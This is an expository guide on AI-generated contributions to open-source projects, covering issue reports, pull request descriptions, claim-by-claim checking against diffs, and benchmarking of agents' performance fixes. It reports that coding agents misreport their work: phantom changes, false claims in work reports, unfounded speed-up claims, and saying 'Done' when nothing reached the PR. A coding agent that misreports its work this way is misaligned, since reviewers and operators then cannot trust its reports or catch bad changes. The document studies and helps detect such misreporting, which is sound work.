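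Miguel de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, is much happier with the change. People who used to send him bug reports about SwiftTerm, his terminal library, now send detailed pull requests, and he takes each one as proof that a user ran into a real problem. That is a fair assumption when people fix what they came across in their own work, but not when someone asks an agent to search an unfamiliar project for faults. Reporters can make the difference clear by stating in the issue whether a person ran into the problem or a tool found it.

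### A minimal issue and a padded one

Ronacher wants issues to contain only the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error or log. The example below is for an invented program, tally, which adds up a column of numbers in a text file. It also includes the version and a guess about the cause, labeled as a guess.

```
Title: tally sum omits the last row if the file has no final newline

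Version: tally 2.4.1 on Ubuntu 24.04

Steps:
  printf 'amount\n10\n20' > a.csv
  tally sum amount a.csv

Observed output: 10
Expected output: 30

With a newline after the 20, the output is 30.

Guess, not checked in the code: tally may only count a row
once it reaches a newline.
```

A maintainer who has tally installed can paste in the two commands and see at once whether the bug exists. The file has only two numbers, so the wrong total shows which one is missing. The reporter tried the file with a final newline, so that result is an observation, separate from the guess. If the guess is wrong, the rest of the issue is still correct, and the steps can become a test for the fix.

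An agent asked to make this issue more thorough might keep the two commands and add claims like these:

| Added claim | What a maintainer has to do to check it |
|---|---|
| "The root cause is an off-by-one error in read_block()." | Find the function, if it exists, and trace the file through it |
| "The mean and export commands are also affected." | Run both commands on files with and without a final newline |
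| "Files over 64 KB may lose rows in the middle." | Create large files of many sizes, since one correct total doesn't rule out the others |
| "This could silently corrupt financial reports." | Judge how people use the program, with nothing to run |
| "The reader should recover from any malformed input." | Decide whether tally ought to accept broken files at all |

The claim about the other commands might be useful, but the reporter could have run them and given the results. The remaining additions turn a check of two commands into reading source code, building test files and settling a design question, none of which makes the original bug easier to confirm.

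A generated report can be short. GNOME Blogs reproduces one that gives the file and line numbers and explains in two sentences when the code fails to release a resource. It includes no steps to reproduce the bug, but a maintainer can check it by reading a few lines of code.

### What to check before filing

As with a pull request, the reporter should first reproduce the bug on the latest version. This is especially important when the steps are AI-generated. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (the steps or code meant to trigger a bug) and 5.14% of others. A reproducer can also run as intended without showing a real bug, for example by calling an internal function with input the program would never give it, so it should start from something a user can do.

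A reported bug may be behaviour that the documentation already describes. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in May 2026, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

The reporter should also look up every function, line number and outside reference, and remove or label anything they haven't confirmed. Stenberg asks people to write the first paragraph themselves, explaining in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it does. If they can't, they don't yet understand the problem well enough to report it. Reporters need to be available for questions afterwards. If the only evidence is a single error that nobody can reproduce, Ronacher would rather have the exact error and nothing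 else.

Liu and colleagues followed similar rules when they filed 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. Maintainers confirmed 37 (70%), rejected two and had not reached a clear verdict on the other 14. The confirmed share in the researchers' main dataset was 25.51%. The rules may not explain the whole gap, because people running a study probably choose and prepare their reports more carefully than most.

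## Writing a pull request description that a reviewer can use

Even a change that a project wants can be hard to review, because the diff shows how the files change but not who needed the change, what else the author considered, or which part the author is least sure of. Reviewers depend on the PR description for this information, but agents often write long descriptions that leave it out.

### What a description is for

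Written guides mostly agree on what belongs in a description. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) draws on 22 sources of advice and lists eight recommended elements: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, a link to the issue, how the change was tested, screenshots, the order in which to read the files, and the kind of feedback the author wants.

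Purpose and reason are easy to confuse. *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions*, a September 2026 post from Laravel, the company behind the PHP web framework, gives the example of a PR that stops users from deleting a workspace while it has active deployments. A reviewer could work out that purpose from the code. The diff wouldn't show the reason, which is that deleting the workspace currently leaves those deployments broken. The example description also includes a request for opinions on one error code its author is unsure about, so the reviewer knows where to look.

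The 57 developers who gave usable answers to a survey by Pirouzkhah and colleagues picked purpose, reason and issue links as the elements of a PR description that most often matter. The researchers also analysed about 80,000 PRs from 156 projects (the data ends in 2019, before coding agents). Most elements had little or no connection with whether a project merged the PR. The main exception was asking for a particular kind of feedback, which only 16% of the PRs did. The odds of a merge were 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for those PRs, so a project that merged 60% of the others would merge about 71 or 72% of these. They also drew more comments and stayed open longer. The request may not have caused the higher merge rate, since contributors may make such requests mainly on changes they already know the project wants.

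The study doesn't show whether giving a reason helps a PR get merged. The language model that labelled the descriptions was right only 30% of the time when it marked a reason as present, so Pirouzkhah and colleagues dropped that element from the analysis.

People often write poor descriptions too. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite earlier research that found 34% of PRs had no description. Rabbi and colleagues cite a study in which about 44% of commit messages left out either what had changed or why.

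### How agents' descriptions fall short

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a query engine for databases. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he complains about PRs from new contributors that have long descriptions of the code but give little context about the problem. An agent has the diff when it writes the description, but it may never have seen the conversation in which somebody asked for the change.

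According to Krishnan (2026), in *Commit Description as a Thinking Tool*, an agent that doesn't know why a change was needed makes up a reason, which may mislead later readers because the real one was completely different. Giving the agent the missing context helps with this, but it doesn't restore a benefit Krishnan got from writing descriptions himself. He used to reread his code as he wrote, and sometimes found a better way to make the change.

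Studies that score descriptions by how closely they match the code can miss this problem. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) used a model to score how closely texts matched in meaning. Agents' commit messages matched the code changes better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68), but their PR descriptions matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions matched their diffs closely.

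A description that only restates the diff would score well on these measures. Mentioning the customer who reported the problem might lower the score, because nothing in the code corresponds to it. Pham and Ghaleb found that high-scoring descriptions tended to have at least 80 words, and they suggest using length to flag brief descriptions for extra review. Such a filter could flag a clear two-sentence description and miss a page-long one that never explains why the change was made.

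A description can be accurate and complete and still go unread. Simon Willison, who develops the data-publishing tool Datasette, makes most of his changes through PRs that Claude Code or Codex opens for him. In *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;* (November 2026), he writes that these agents describe the problem, the solution and the testing accurately. His reaction is still "I'm not reading all of that", even when he directed the work himself.

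Willison objects that these descriptions take longer to read than they took to write, and that nobody has picked out the parts worth reading. False descriptions are a separate problem. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between the description and the code in 1.7% of agentic PRs.

### How length and format differ between agents

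Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared the descriptions of 33,596 PRs by five agents in the AIDev dataset. The table gives each agent's most distinctive style features, the share of its PRs that projects merged and the median time before a PR was closed or merged.

| Agent | Description style | Merged | Median time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Many headings and lists for its length | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
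| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Code | Long, with emoji | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists, standardised titles | 53.8% | 8.9 hours |
| Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues report that pull requests with more structured descriptions tend to get faster responses. They suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers, but add that the pull requests with faster responses may simply contain easier changes or better code.

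The paper's measure of structure also tends to give short descriptions higher scores, because it counts headings and list items per 1,000 characters. A 39-word description with about 250 characters and two headings would score 8, while a 480-word description with about 3,000 characters and seven headings would score 2.3.

How quickly a PR closes is also a poor guide to whether a reviewer read its description. Operators often merge Codex's PRs at once, and half of them closed within about a minute, which leaves a reviewer little time to use the headings.

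### Why rejected fixes have longer descriptions

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi and colleagues found that rejected performance fixes had a median description of 271 words, compared with 97 for merged ones. The rejected descriptions also had more headings, bullet points, bold text, emoji and promotional words. The difference in length may not mean that maintainers reject fixes because their descriptions are long.

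The difference disappeared when Qi and colleagues examined each agent separately. Merged and rejected fixes did not differ significantly in length for Copilot (p = 0.75), Codex (p = 0.89) or Devin (p = 0.53). If length had no connection with the outcome, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large more than half the time.

The overall gap comes from the mix of agents. Codex writes short descriptions and gets most of its fixes merged, while Copilot writes long ones and gets about half merged.

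| Agent | Median description | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 39 words | 296 | 112 |
| Copilot | 393 words | 200 | 197 |

Suppose that every Codex description had exactly 39 words and every Copilot description exactly 393. Each agent's merged and rejected descriptions would then be the same length, so length could have no effect within either agent. But Codex wrote 296 of the 496 merged fixes, so the median length for merged fixes would be 39 words. Copilot wrote 197 of the 309 rejected fixes, so the median for those would be 393 words.

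The mix of agents alone would therefore make rejected descriptions look ten times as long as merged ones. The actual gap is smaller because each agent's descriptions vary in length and the full data include four other agents.

The same thing happens within a single type of project, software libraries. Merged fixes there had a median description of 45 words and rejected ones 217, but Codex had written 63% of the merged fixes and only 21% of the rejected ones. Qi and colleagues also built a statistical model of which fixes projects merged. Adding the agent's identity doubled the model's measure of fit, from 0.053 to 0.106. Adding six features of the description, including its length, then raised it only to 0.119.

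Two of Copilot's fixes had descriptions that were almost identical in length and format. One had 477 words and the other 480, and each had seven headings and 15 bullet points. The owner of a personal portfolio site merged one after 18 minutes. The other, for the game engine Nu, closed after seven days without a comment. The portfolio project had merged seven of its eight other closed agentic PRs, and Nu had merged two of 14. The code changes also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a project's history, but it shows that a description's format can be a poor guide to whether a PR will be merged.

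Long descriptions may still take up reviewers' time. Whether a project merges a PR doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the description. At 240 words a minute, Copilot's median description takes a little over a minute and a half to read, and Codex's takes about ten seconds. Some maintainers might spend the extra time and make the same decision. Others may have skipped the description, in which case its length could hardly have affected the outcome.

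The comparison also covers only the description lengths that each agent normally produces. Testing whether shorter descriptions would help Copilot would require comparing short and long descriptions of the same changes. Earlier research on PRs, cited by Pirouzkhah and colleagues, found no significant link between description length and merging, but length explained how long a PR stayed open better than any other factor studied. This is probably partly because complicated changes need longer explanations.

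### Writing by hand, folding text away and showing evidence

A Laravel post argues that developers should write their own descriptions even when an agent wrote most of the code. Writing the description makes them work out what changed, why, and what consequences the diff doesn't make obvious. A developer who has to ask the agent for these answers probably needs to spend more time on the change. The post also warns against "Claude confidence", where a developer adopts the agent's certainty that the code is correct without understanding the code.

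Several projects require contributors to write their own pull request descriptions. Jellyfin's *LLM/"AI" Development Policy* requires contributors to its media server to explain in their own words what they are changing and why. The project will close or delete submissions that break this rule. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, also bans AI-generated descriptions. Both allow machine translation if the contributor discloses it. Graphite's *AI contribution policy* tells people with imperfect English to try their best, because the graphics editor's maintainers prefer that to "AI babble".

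A handwritten description gives maintainers some evidence that a person understands the change, and that person may be the only one who knows the reason for it. Writing the description also slows contributors down, which maintainers might welcome, since Lamb has seen contributors submit ten or more PRs in a day. Krishnan used to spend five to ten minutes describing a major change, so ten such descriptions would take 50 to 100 minutes.

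A rule about who writes a description is hard to enforce, and people can write vague descriptions without a language model. The *LLM-Generated Contributions Policy* of DebOps, a server-management project, instead sets a standard for the text. It lets a language model write an entire commit message if a person reviews it and the message explains the motivation for the change without verbose filler. This is easier for busy contributors, but gives maintainers less assurance that the contributor could have explained the change alone.

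Willison proposes a solution that takes less work. He begins the PR with a short opening that he has approved, sometimes with a screenshot, and puts the agent's full text in an HTML `<details>` element labeled with the model's name. GitHub hides that text until the reader clicks the label. One of his openings, which takes a few seconds to read, explains that Datasette was loading a 220 KB editing script on every table, row and database page, even for people who couldn't edit anything, and that the script now loads only when someone who can edit first uses an editing feature.

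Willison sometimes takes the opening from the agent's own text, promising only that he has judged it worth reading. That works well for his own projects, where readers know him, but a maintainer has less reason to trust a stranger's selection. The hidden text can also contain mistakes that nobody has caught. The stricter *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared test suite for web browsers, requires contributors to write the description themselves. They must label any generated text and put it inside a `<details>` element, or in a block quote if it is no longer than one paragraph.

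Evidence can replace much of the prose. Richard (2026), in *What My Pull Requests Look Like Now*, tells his agents to choose evidence that fits the change:

| Change | What the PR shows |
|---|---|
| Page design | The same part of the page before and after, at the same size |
| Bug fix | The same input and the result from each version |
| Speed or cost | Repeated measurements of the same work on each version |
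| Command or build | The actual output before and after |
| New programming interface | Code that uses it |

An assistant on the website of Nuxt, a web framework, couldn't read long passages that people pasted into it, and one of his PRs fixed this. The PR shows the assistant's answers to the same question about the same pasted error log before and after the fix. The output also revealed that the old version had mislabelled the log as a YAML file, a format for settings. A reviewer would not have learned about this second bug from a description that said only that the assistant could now read pasted text.

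Richard also begins his descriptions by stating that an agent wrote the PR for him, how much he contributed to the design, and whether he has reviewed the code. If he hasn't, the reviewer knows they are the first person to read it.

Screenshots, videos and before-and-after output save the reviewer from recreating what the author saw, but they cover only the cases that the author or agent chose to show. Eleven screenshots and two videos were useful for a redesign of Nuxt's showcase page, but would be a burden for a small fix. The description still needs a sentence or two on why the change was wanted, because before-and-after output doesn't show that.

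Laravel, Willison and Richard argue from experience and give no measurements of review time, but their proposals fit together fairly well. A person can supply the reason and the open questions, an agent can collect the evidence, and any remaining detail can go in a folded section. In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) goes further for teams whose members trust each other. For a routine PR, the author would write only one sentence that gives the change and its reason and tells colleagues they don't need to review it further. For other PRs, the author would ask a specific question, such as whether a new default setting could cause a failure. Outside contributors can't expect maintainers to skip the review, but they can still ask a specific question.

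### A padded description rewritten

The previous section used an invented program, tally, which left out the last row of a file with no final newline. An agent that fixed this bug might write the following description:

```
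## Summary
This PR improves the reliability of file reading in tally by
ensuring that all rows are processed correctly.

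## Changes
- Updated `read_rows()` to handle the end of the file
- Added a check for leftover text after the main loop
- Added `test_no_final_newline`
- Updated the changelog

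## Implementation details
Previously, `read_rows()` returned a row each time it reached a
newline. It now also returns any text left when the file ends.

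## Testing
- Added a unit test for files without a final newline
- All existing tests pass

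## Compatibility
This change is fully backward compatible.
```

The summary would suit almost any repair to a file reader. The next two parts repeat the diff, and CI will report whether the tests pass. The last line asks the reviewer to take compatibility on trust, although the fix changes the results of every command that uses the same reader. The operator could write this instead:

```
tally sum leaves out the last row of a file that has no final
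newline (issue 212). Our bank's exports end that way, so our
monthly totals were too low.
```

  printf 'amount\n10\n20' > a.csv
  tally sum amount a.csv

  Before: 10
  After:  30

tally mean uses the same reader, so its result for this file
changes from 10 to 15.

Please look at tally export. It adds its own newline, and I'm
not sure whether it could now write an empty last row.

<details>
<summary>Full description by the agent</summary>
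...
</details>
```

The reviewer now knows who had the problem and can check the fix by pasting in two commands. The change to `tally mean` is easy to see, and the question about `tally export` points the reviewer to the part most likely to need attention. A maintainer who wants the agent's account of `read_rows()` can open the folded section.

The agent could have produced nearly all of this, including the test output and the warning about `tally mean`. But it couldn't have known about the bank's exports unless someone told it or the issue mentioned them. If an agent hasn't been given the reason for a change, it should ask the operator or leave the reason out, so that the reviewer can ask about it. If the agent invents a reason, the reviewer may accept it, and it then stays in the project's history.

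## Checking the description against the diff

A short, clear PR description can still be false. It may say that the author updated the changelog when the diff doesn't touch that file. Researchers call a mismatch between a description and its diff a message-code inconsistency. They call a change that the description claims but the diff doesn't contain a phantom change. Reviewers can find these errors by reading, but they have to run the code to check a claim that it is faster.

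### How often descriptions and diffs disagree

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong and colleagues scored how well each description matched its diff in 23,247 closed PRs by five agents from the AIDev dataset. They flagged the 406 lowest-scoring PRs (1.7%) as highly inconsistent.

| Agent | PRs | Flagged | Merged, flagged PRs | Merged, other PRs |
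|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot's rate was about twenty times Devin's. The rate also varied by task type, from 1.0% for tests and documentation to 4.0% for chores (routine upkeep).

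The researchers read 974 PRs by hand, including 374 chosen because the score had flagged them. In 432 of the 974, the description partly or wholly failed to match the diff. The main problem in 45.4% of these mismatched PRs was phantom changes, where the description claimed work that nobody did. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or boilerplate text. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while Cursor's most common problem was omitted changes (52.8%). All these percentages are shares of the mismatched PRs, not of all agent PRs.

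### How the score works, and what it misses

The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. File type checks whether the PR changes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task type checks whether the wording suits the PR's label, such as bug fix or new feature. Gong and colleagues gave file type the most weight because it is the most concrete, and they flagged every PR scoring below 0.61.

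The table applies the formula to three invented descriptions of changes to tally, the made-up program from the previous sections.

| Description | Scope | File type | Task type | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims new tests, but no test file changed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Brief and true, for a large change | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Claims a fix to `tally export`, but only the code for `tally sum` changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | No |

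The first description contains a phantom change, and the score only just flags it. The second is accurate but is flagged for being short. Adding words until scope reached 0.2 would raise the total to 0.61 and remove the flag, even if the extra words gave the reviewer no useful information. The measure can therefore reward the padding that reviewers complain about. The third description also contains a phantom change, but it gets full marks because both commands are ordinary source code and the length and wording look right. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss subtle mismatches and penalise short, accurate descriptions.

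They tested it on 600 PRs that two of them had labelled by hand, chosen to cover all the agents, task types and score levels. Of the PRs it flagged, 74% were misaligned (precision 0.742), and it caught 55% of all the misaligned PRs (recall 0.548). These rates correspond to 31 flagged PRs, 23 of them correctly flagged, and 19 misaligned PRs that the score missed. The rates may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 0.61 threshold using labelled PRs from the same study.

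The true share of misleading descriptions is probably higher than 1.7%. The 19 missed PRs were 3.3% of the 569 unflagged ones in the sample. If the same share held for all 22,841 unflagged PRs, about 760 more would be misaligned, bringing the total share to about 4.6%. That estimate may be too high, because the sample contained more low-scoring PRs than a random one would. But the test counted partly misaligned descriptions as acceptable, so a stricter definition would give a higher figure.

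### Why projects merged fewer of the flagged pull requests

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged PRs and 80.0% of the others, a gap of 52 percentage points. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote more than half of the flagged PRs. Projects merged only eight of its 234 flagged PRs. For the other four agents together, projects merged about 62% of the flagged PRs and 82% of the rest, a gap of 20 points.

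Many of Copilot's flagged PRs may have been unfinished jobs. Gong and colleagues advise operators to make sure that the agent has committed its changes, and reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). If an agent announces a fix but stops before committing any code, an honest description would save the reviewer some confusion, but the project would still have nothing to merge.

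Gong and colleagues also built statistical models that accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Flagged descriptions were still associated with fewer merges and longer waits. But the models didn't include the quality of the code or whether the agent had finished the job, and either could explain both a bad description and a rejection. The researchers say their study doesn't establish cause and effect.

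Flagged PRs that were merged stayed open for an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for unflagged ones. The first average covers only 115 PRs, and a few very slow ones raise it considerably. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of them, which averaged about 34 hours, compared with 13 hours for the unflagged PRs in the same breakdown. The three missing PRs must have stayed open for an average of about five weeks.

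Gong and colleagues describe the difference between 55.8 and 16.0 hours as around 40 wasted hours per PR. But this is how long the PR stayed open, not how long people spent reviewing it. Flagged PRs also received fewer reviews than the others (an average of 0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). Reviewers may have spent time reading without leaving a comment, but the data don't show that these PRs took them more work.

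### Why similar wording can hide a false claim

Two studies from the previous section found that agents' descriptions or commit messages closely match their code. This doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues, because a text can be about the right subject and still be wrong. Suppose a diff changes how tally reads files with no final newline but adds no test, and the description says "Added a test for files with no final newline". The description is false, even though almost every word in it fits the diff.

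Both studies used embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two texts are in meaning. With one embedding model, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* found an average similarity of 0.94 for agentic PRs and 0.93 for human ones. The lowest score for any agentic PR was 0.72, so a score that looks high may still mean a poor match. A small share of false descriptions would also barely change the average. If 1.7% of descriptions scored 0.2 lower than the rest, the average would fall by about 0.003.

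That comparison also covers only merged PRs with complete diffs. The same filter would remove at least 291 of the 406 PRs that Gong and colleagues flagged, because projects never merged them.

Pham and Ghaleb compared PR descriptions with commit messages, which the agent usually writes too. If the agent makes the same false claim in both, the two texts will still match. Pham and Ghaleb caution that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

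Gong and colleagues tested an embedding model on their own 600 labelled PRs. Its F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.150, compared with 0.630 for their score. Only 8.3% of the PRs it flagged were misaligned, compared with about 7% of the whole sample, so it did little better than picking PRs at random. This shows how poorly similarity can work as a check for false claims, though it doesn't directly test the results of the two similarity studies, because the embedding model was different.

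In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model make true commit messages false by replacing a function name, turning "add" into "remove", or mentioning a change that was never made. They asked six other models to separate the true messages from the false ones. The weakest was right 62.8% of the time and the best 85.6%. A false purpose was harder to detect than a wrong file or component, probably because checking it requires understanding what the code is for. The published rates for missed errors and false alarms don't fit the dataset's counts of true and false messages, so overall accuracy is the safer figure.

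### Reports by newer agents

The PRs that Gong and colleagues studied date from 2025 or just before. More recent evidence comes from the reports agents give developers after finishing a task. These reports aren't PR descriptions, but an agent may well repeat their claims when it opens a PR.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. In other SWE-chat sessions, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the import. Another said a fix was "already on that PR", but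 the project had merged the PR more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

The difference between the 1.7% and the 37% doesn't show that agents have become less accurate. Gong and colleagues gave each description one overall score. Yang and colleagues checked individual claims and counted a report toward the 37% if even one claim failed. Reports had nearly six claims each in the part of the study that tested detectors. Many of the claims they checked were also about test runs or deployments, which a diff can't confirm.

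*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a trend. The study examined 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. That share grew over time, but the overall rate of objections fell, so misreporting may not have become more common. The study also misses false reports that developers didn't notice.

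Detectors have improved. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the session record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They warn that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors. An outside maintainer usually couldn't use the detector this way, because the operator keeps the session record.

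Other automated judges have been too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, rechecked by hand 99 claims that a language model had judged. They found 63 unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. They decided not to draw any conclusions from the model's verdicts.

A simple program can be more consistent than a language model when the question is only about files. In *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), a language model judged three kinds of evidence in PRs, while a fixed rule decided whether changed code had a matching test. When the researchers repeated the process on the same PRs, the model's verdicts changed in 26 to 39% of cases and the rule's never did. But the rule was not necessarily accurate, since it matched human labels on only 11 of 25 PRs, although the two labellers often disagreed with each other. Programs are best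 kept to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a named file appears in the diff.

### Checking a description claim by claim

An operator can check a single description without a special detector by listing each factual statement, noting the file and line that support it, and deleting or correcting any unsupported statement. An agent can prepare the list, but a person should open the lines it cites.

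Suppose the fix to tally changes only `reader.py` and `tests/test_reader.py`. The check might look like this:

| Statement | Support | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "`read_rows()` now returns any text left after the last newline" | `reader.py`, lines 41–44 | Keep |
| "Added `test_no_final_newline`" | `tests/test_reader.py`, line 88 | Keep |
| "Updated the changelog" | None | Delete, or update the changelog |
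| "Removed the unused `count_lines()` function" | `reader.py`, line 3, removes only an import | Change to "Removed an unused import" |
| "Our bank's exports have no final newline" | Issue 212 | Keep, with a link to the issue |
| "All existing tests pass" | Nothing in the diff | Link to the test run, or delete |

Nothing in the diff supports the statement about the bank, but deleting it would leave the description without the reason for the change. The operator should instead check the statement against the issue or ask the person who requested the work.

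The cited line has to do what the statement says. In the tooltip case, a search for "tooltip" would have found the import and seemed to confirm the claim. The reviewer would have had to look for the code that displays the tooltip.

The operator should use the diff shown on the PR page, since the agent's local copy may contain work that never reached the PR. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the PR was tracking a branch in the contributor's fork, so the PR hadn't changed. Descriptions go out of date when a reviewer asks for corrections, so the operator needs to repeat the check after each new commit.

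Checking the statements in a description won't reveal what it leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports mention only about one in eleven of their actions. Many omissions are harmless, because nobody needs a list of every file the agent opened, but some matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues cite event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. In 2018, someone added a dependency to it that contained code for stealing Bitcoin keys, and the commit message described a routine update.

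After checking the statements, the operator should go through the list of changed files and make sure the description accounts for each important change. One sentence can cover twenty renamed files, but a new dependency or a changed permission needs its own mention. Reviewers can make the same check. The ten-minute routine in GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* starts with the file list and the size of the diff, so the reviewer has an idea of what the description should cover.

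Yang and colleagues recommend similar checks before accepting an agent's work, especially of claims that affect what people merge or deploy. They haven't tested whether this leads to better decisions. A reviewer with little time could start with the claims about tests, security and removed code, because a mistake there is likely to do more harm than a wrong count of changed files.

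## Running the change to test what it claims

Reading a diff can't confirm that a change makes a program faster, fixes a bug or passes all the tests, because these claims are about what happens when the code runs. For example, Codex wrote a fix for wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio in web pages. The fix was supposed to save a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. The new code checks whether the saved data belongs to the current audio, but it never fills in the field that the check relies on, so the library still recomputes the data. The project's owner merged the fix after four minutes without a comment. Qi and colleagues spotted the mistake in the diff, but timing two zooms would have revealed it to someone who had never read the code.

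### How the study chose and reran performance fixes

For *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi and colleagues searched the PRs from popular repositories in version 4 of AIDev for changes meant mainly to reduce the time, memory or other resources a product uses. A text filter kept 7,660 candidates, and language models narrowed these to 1,613. The researchers read these and confirmed that 1,262 were performance fixes, made by six agents in 582 repositories. Most of the rest were new features or refactoring that only mentioned performance. Projects had merged 625 of the fixes, rejected 480 and left 157 open.

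Only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark, and reviewers asked for a measurement in 13 of the 480 rejected ones. In one of those 13, Copilot had cached some data for a game's renderer. A reviewer asked what this saved "in real world terms", and Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described".

To test such claims, Qi and colleagues randomly selected 30 rejected fixes that reported a measurement, balanced across five programming languages. Seven could not run because they needed a live database or a very large build. For each of the other 23, a Claude Opus agent ran the same job three times on the base and three times on the head. The researchers told the agent what each PR claimed but not whether the project had merged it.

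The researchers divided the base's cost by the head's cost to get the speed-up, so 2 means that the new code takes half as long. They counted a claim as holding if the measured gain was at least half the claimed one:

measured speed-up − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speed-up − 1)

For the claim to hold fully, a fix claimed to be three times as fast had to be at least twice as fast. If the PR gave no number, the fix had to be at least 1.2 times as fast. If the fix gave a smaller speedup than required, the claim counted as partly holding.

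The claim held in 6 of the 23 fixes, partly held in 4 and failed in 13. The median speed-up was 1.02, or almost nothing.

### Why the rejected fixes fell short

Six of the 13 failed fixes made the software slower:

| Project | What the fix was supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| rsbuild | Remove duplicate file paths 2 to 7 times as fast | Took 2.5 times as long with 1,000 paths |
| opteryx | Apply a query's row limit earlier | Applied it later, and a 1,000-row query ran 80 times slower |
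| A Blender add-on | Cache the links between parents and children | Ran a benchmark with many springs 57 times slower |
| dragonfly | Cut processor use by 98% | Used about 1.8 times as much for each cached query |
| taiga-ui | Draw only the open parts of a tree | Still created all 1,110 entries and was 18% slower |
| cal.com | Speed up time-zone handling | Was 25% slower and returned half the time slots for one time zone |

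The PR for the Blender add-on included a profile, which records where a program spends its time. But the "before" and "after" runs used the same branch, so any difference between them was noise. Printing the commit at the start of each run would make this mistake easy to notice.

Another five fixes made no measurable difference. The description of one, for the project softmaple, said that it split the code into chunks, but the diff didn't do this, and the base and head produced identical builds. A second fix to the Blender add-on crashed before its benchmark finished.

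In the last of the 13, for the project cosh, the head didn't contain the reordering that the description presented as the improvement. The head did run 1.95 times as fast, but the researchers didn't credit the speedup to the missing reordering. Comparing the description with the diff would have exposed the phantom changes in both this fix and softmaple's without running any code.

Two of the ten fixes that held or partly held broke something else. A fix for vibetunnel, which shows a terminal in the browser, sent 75% fewer updates when output came in bursts, but the display froze for four seconds when output was steady. The other, for browser-use, was 1.19 times as fast but found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page.

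Other rejected changes worked well. One cut memory allocations per operation from 218 to 27, and another reduced the redrawing of a chart by a factor of 37.

### Merged fixes that were slower or behaved differently

Qi and colleagues tested merged fixes more thoroughly. They chose 30 that changed a test file and could be built and run without a network, database or user interface. They ran each version at three workload sizes, with 12 separate launches per size, and judged the fix by the results at the largest size. To count as delivering a speed-up, a fix had to make the code at least 5% faster by a statistically clear margin. If the PR claimed a specific speed-up, the confidence interval for the measured speed-up also had to reach that figure.

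Of the 30 fixes, 18 did what was claimed, three were faster but by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or were slower. The claims for only ten fixes included a specific number, and four of those fixes reached it.

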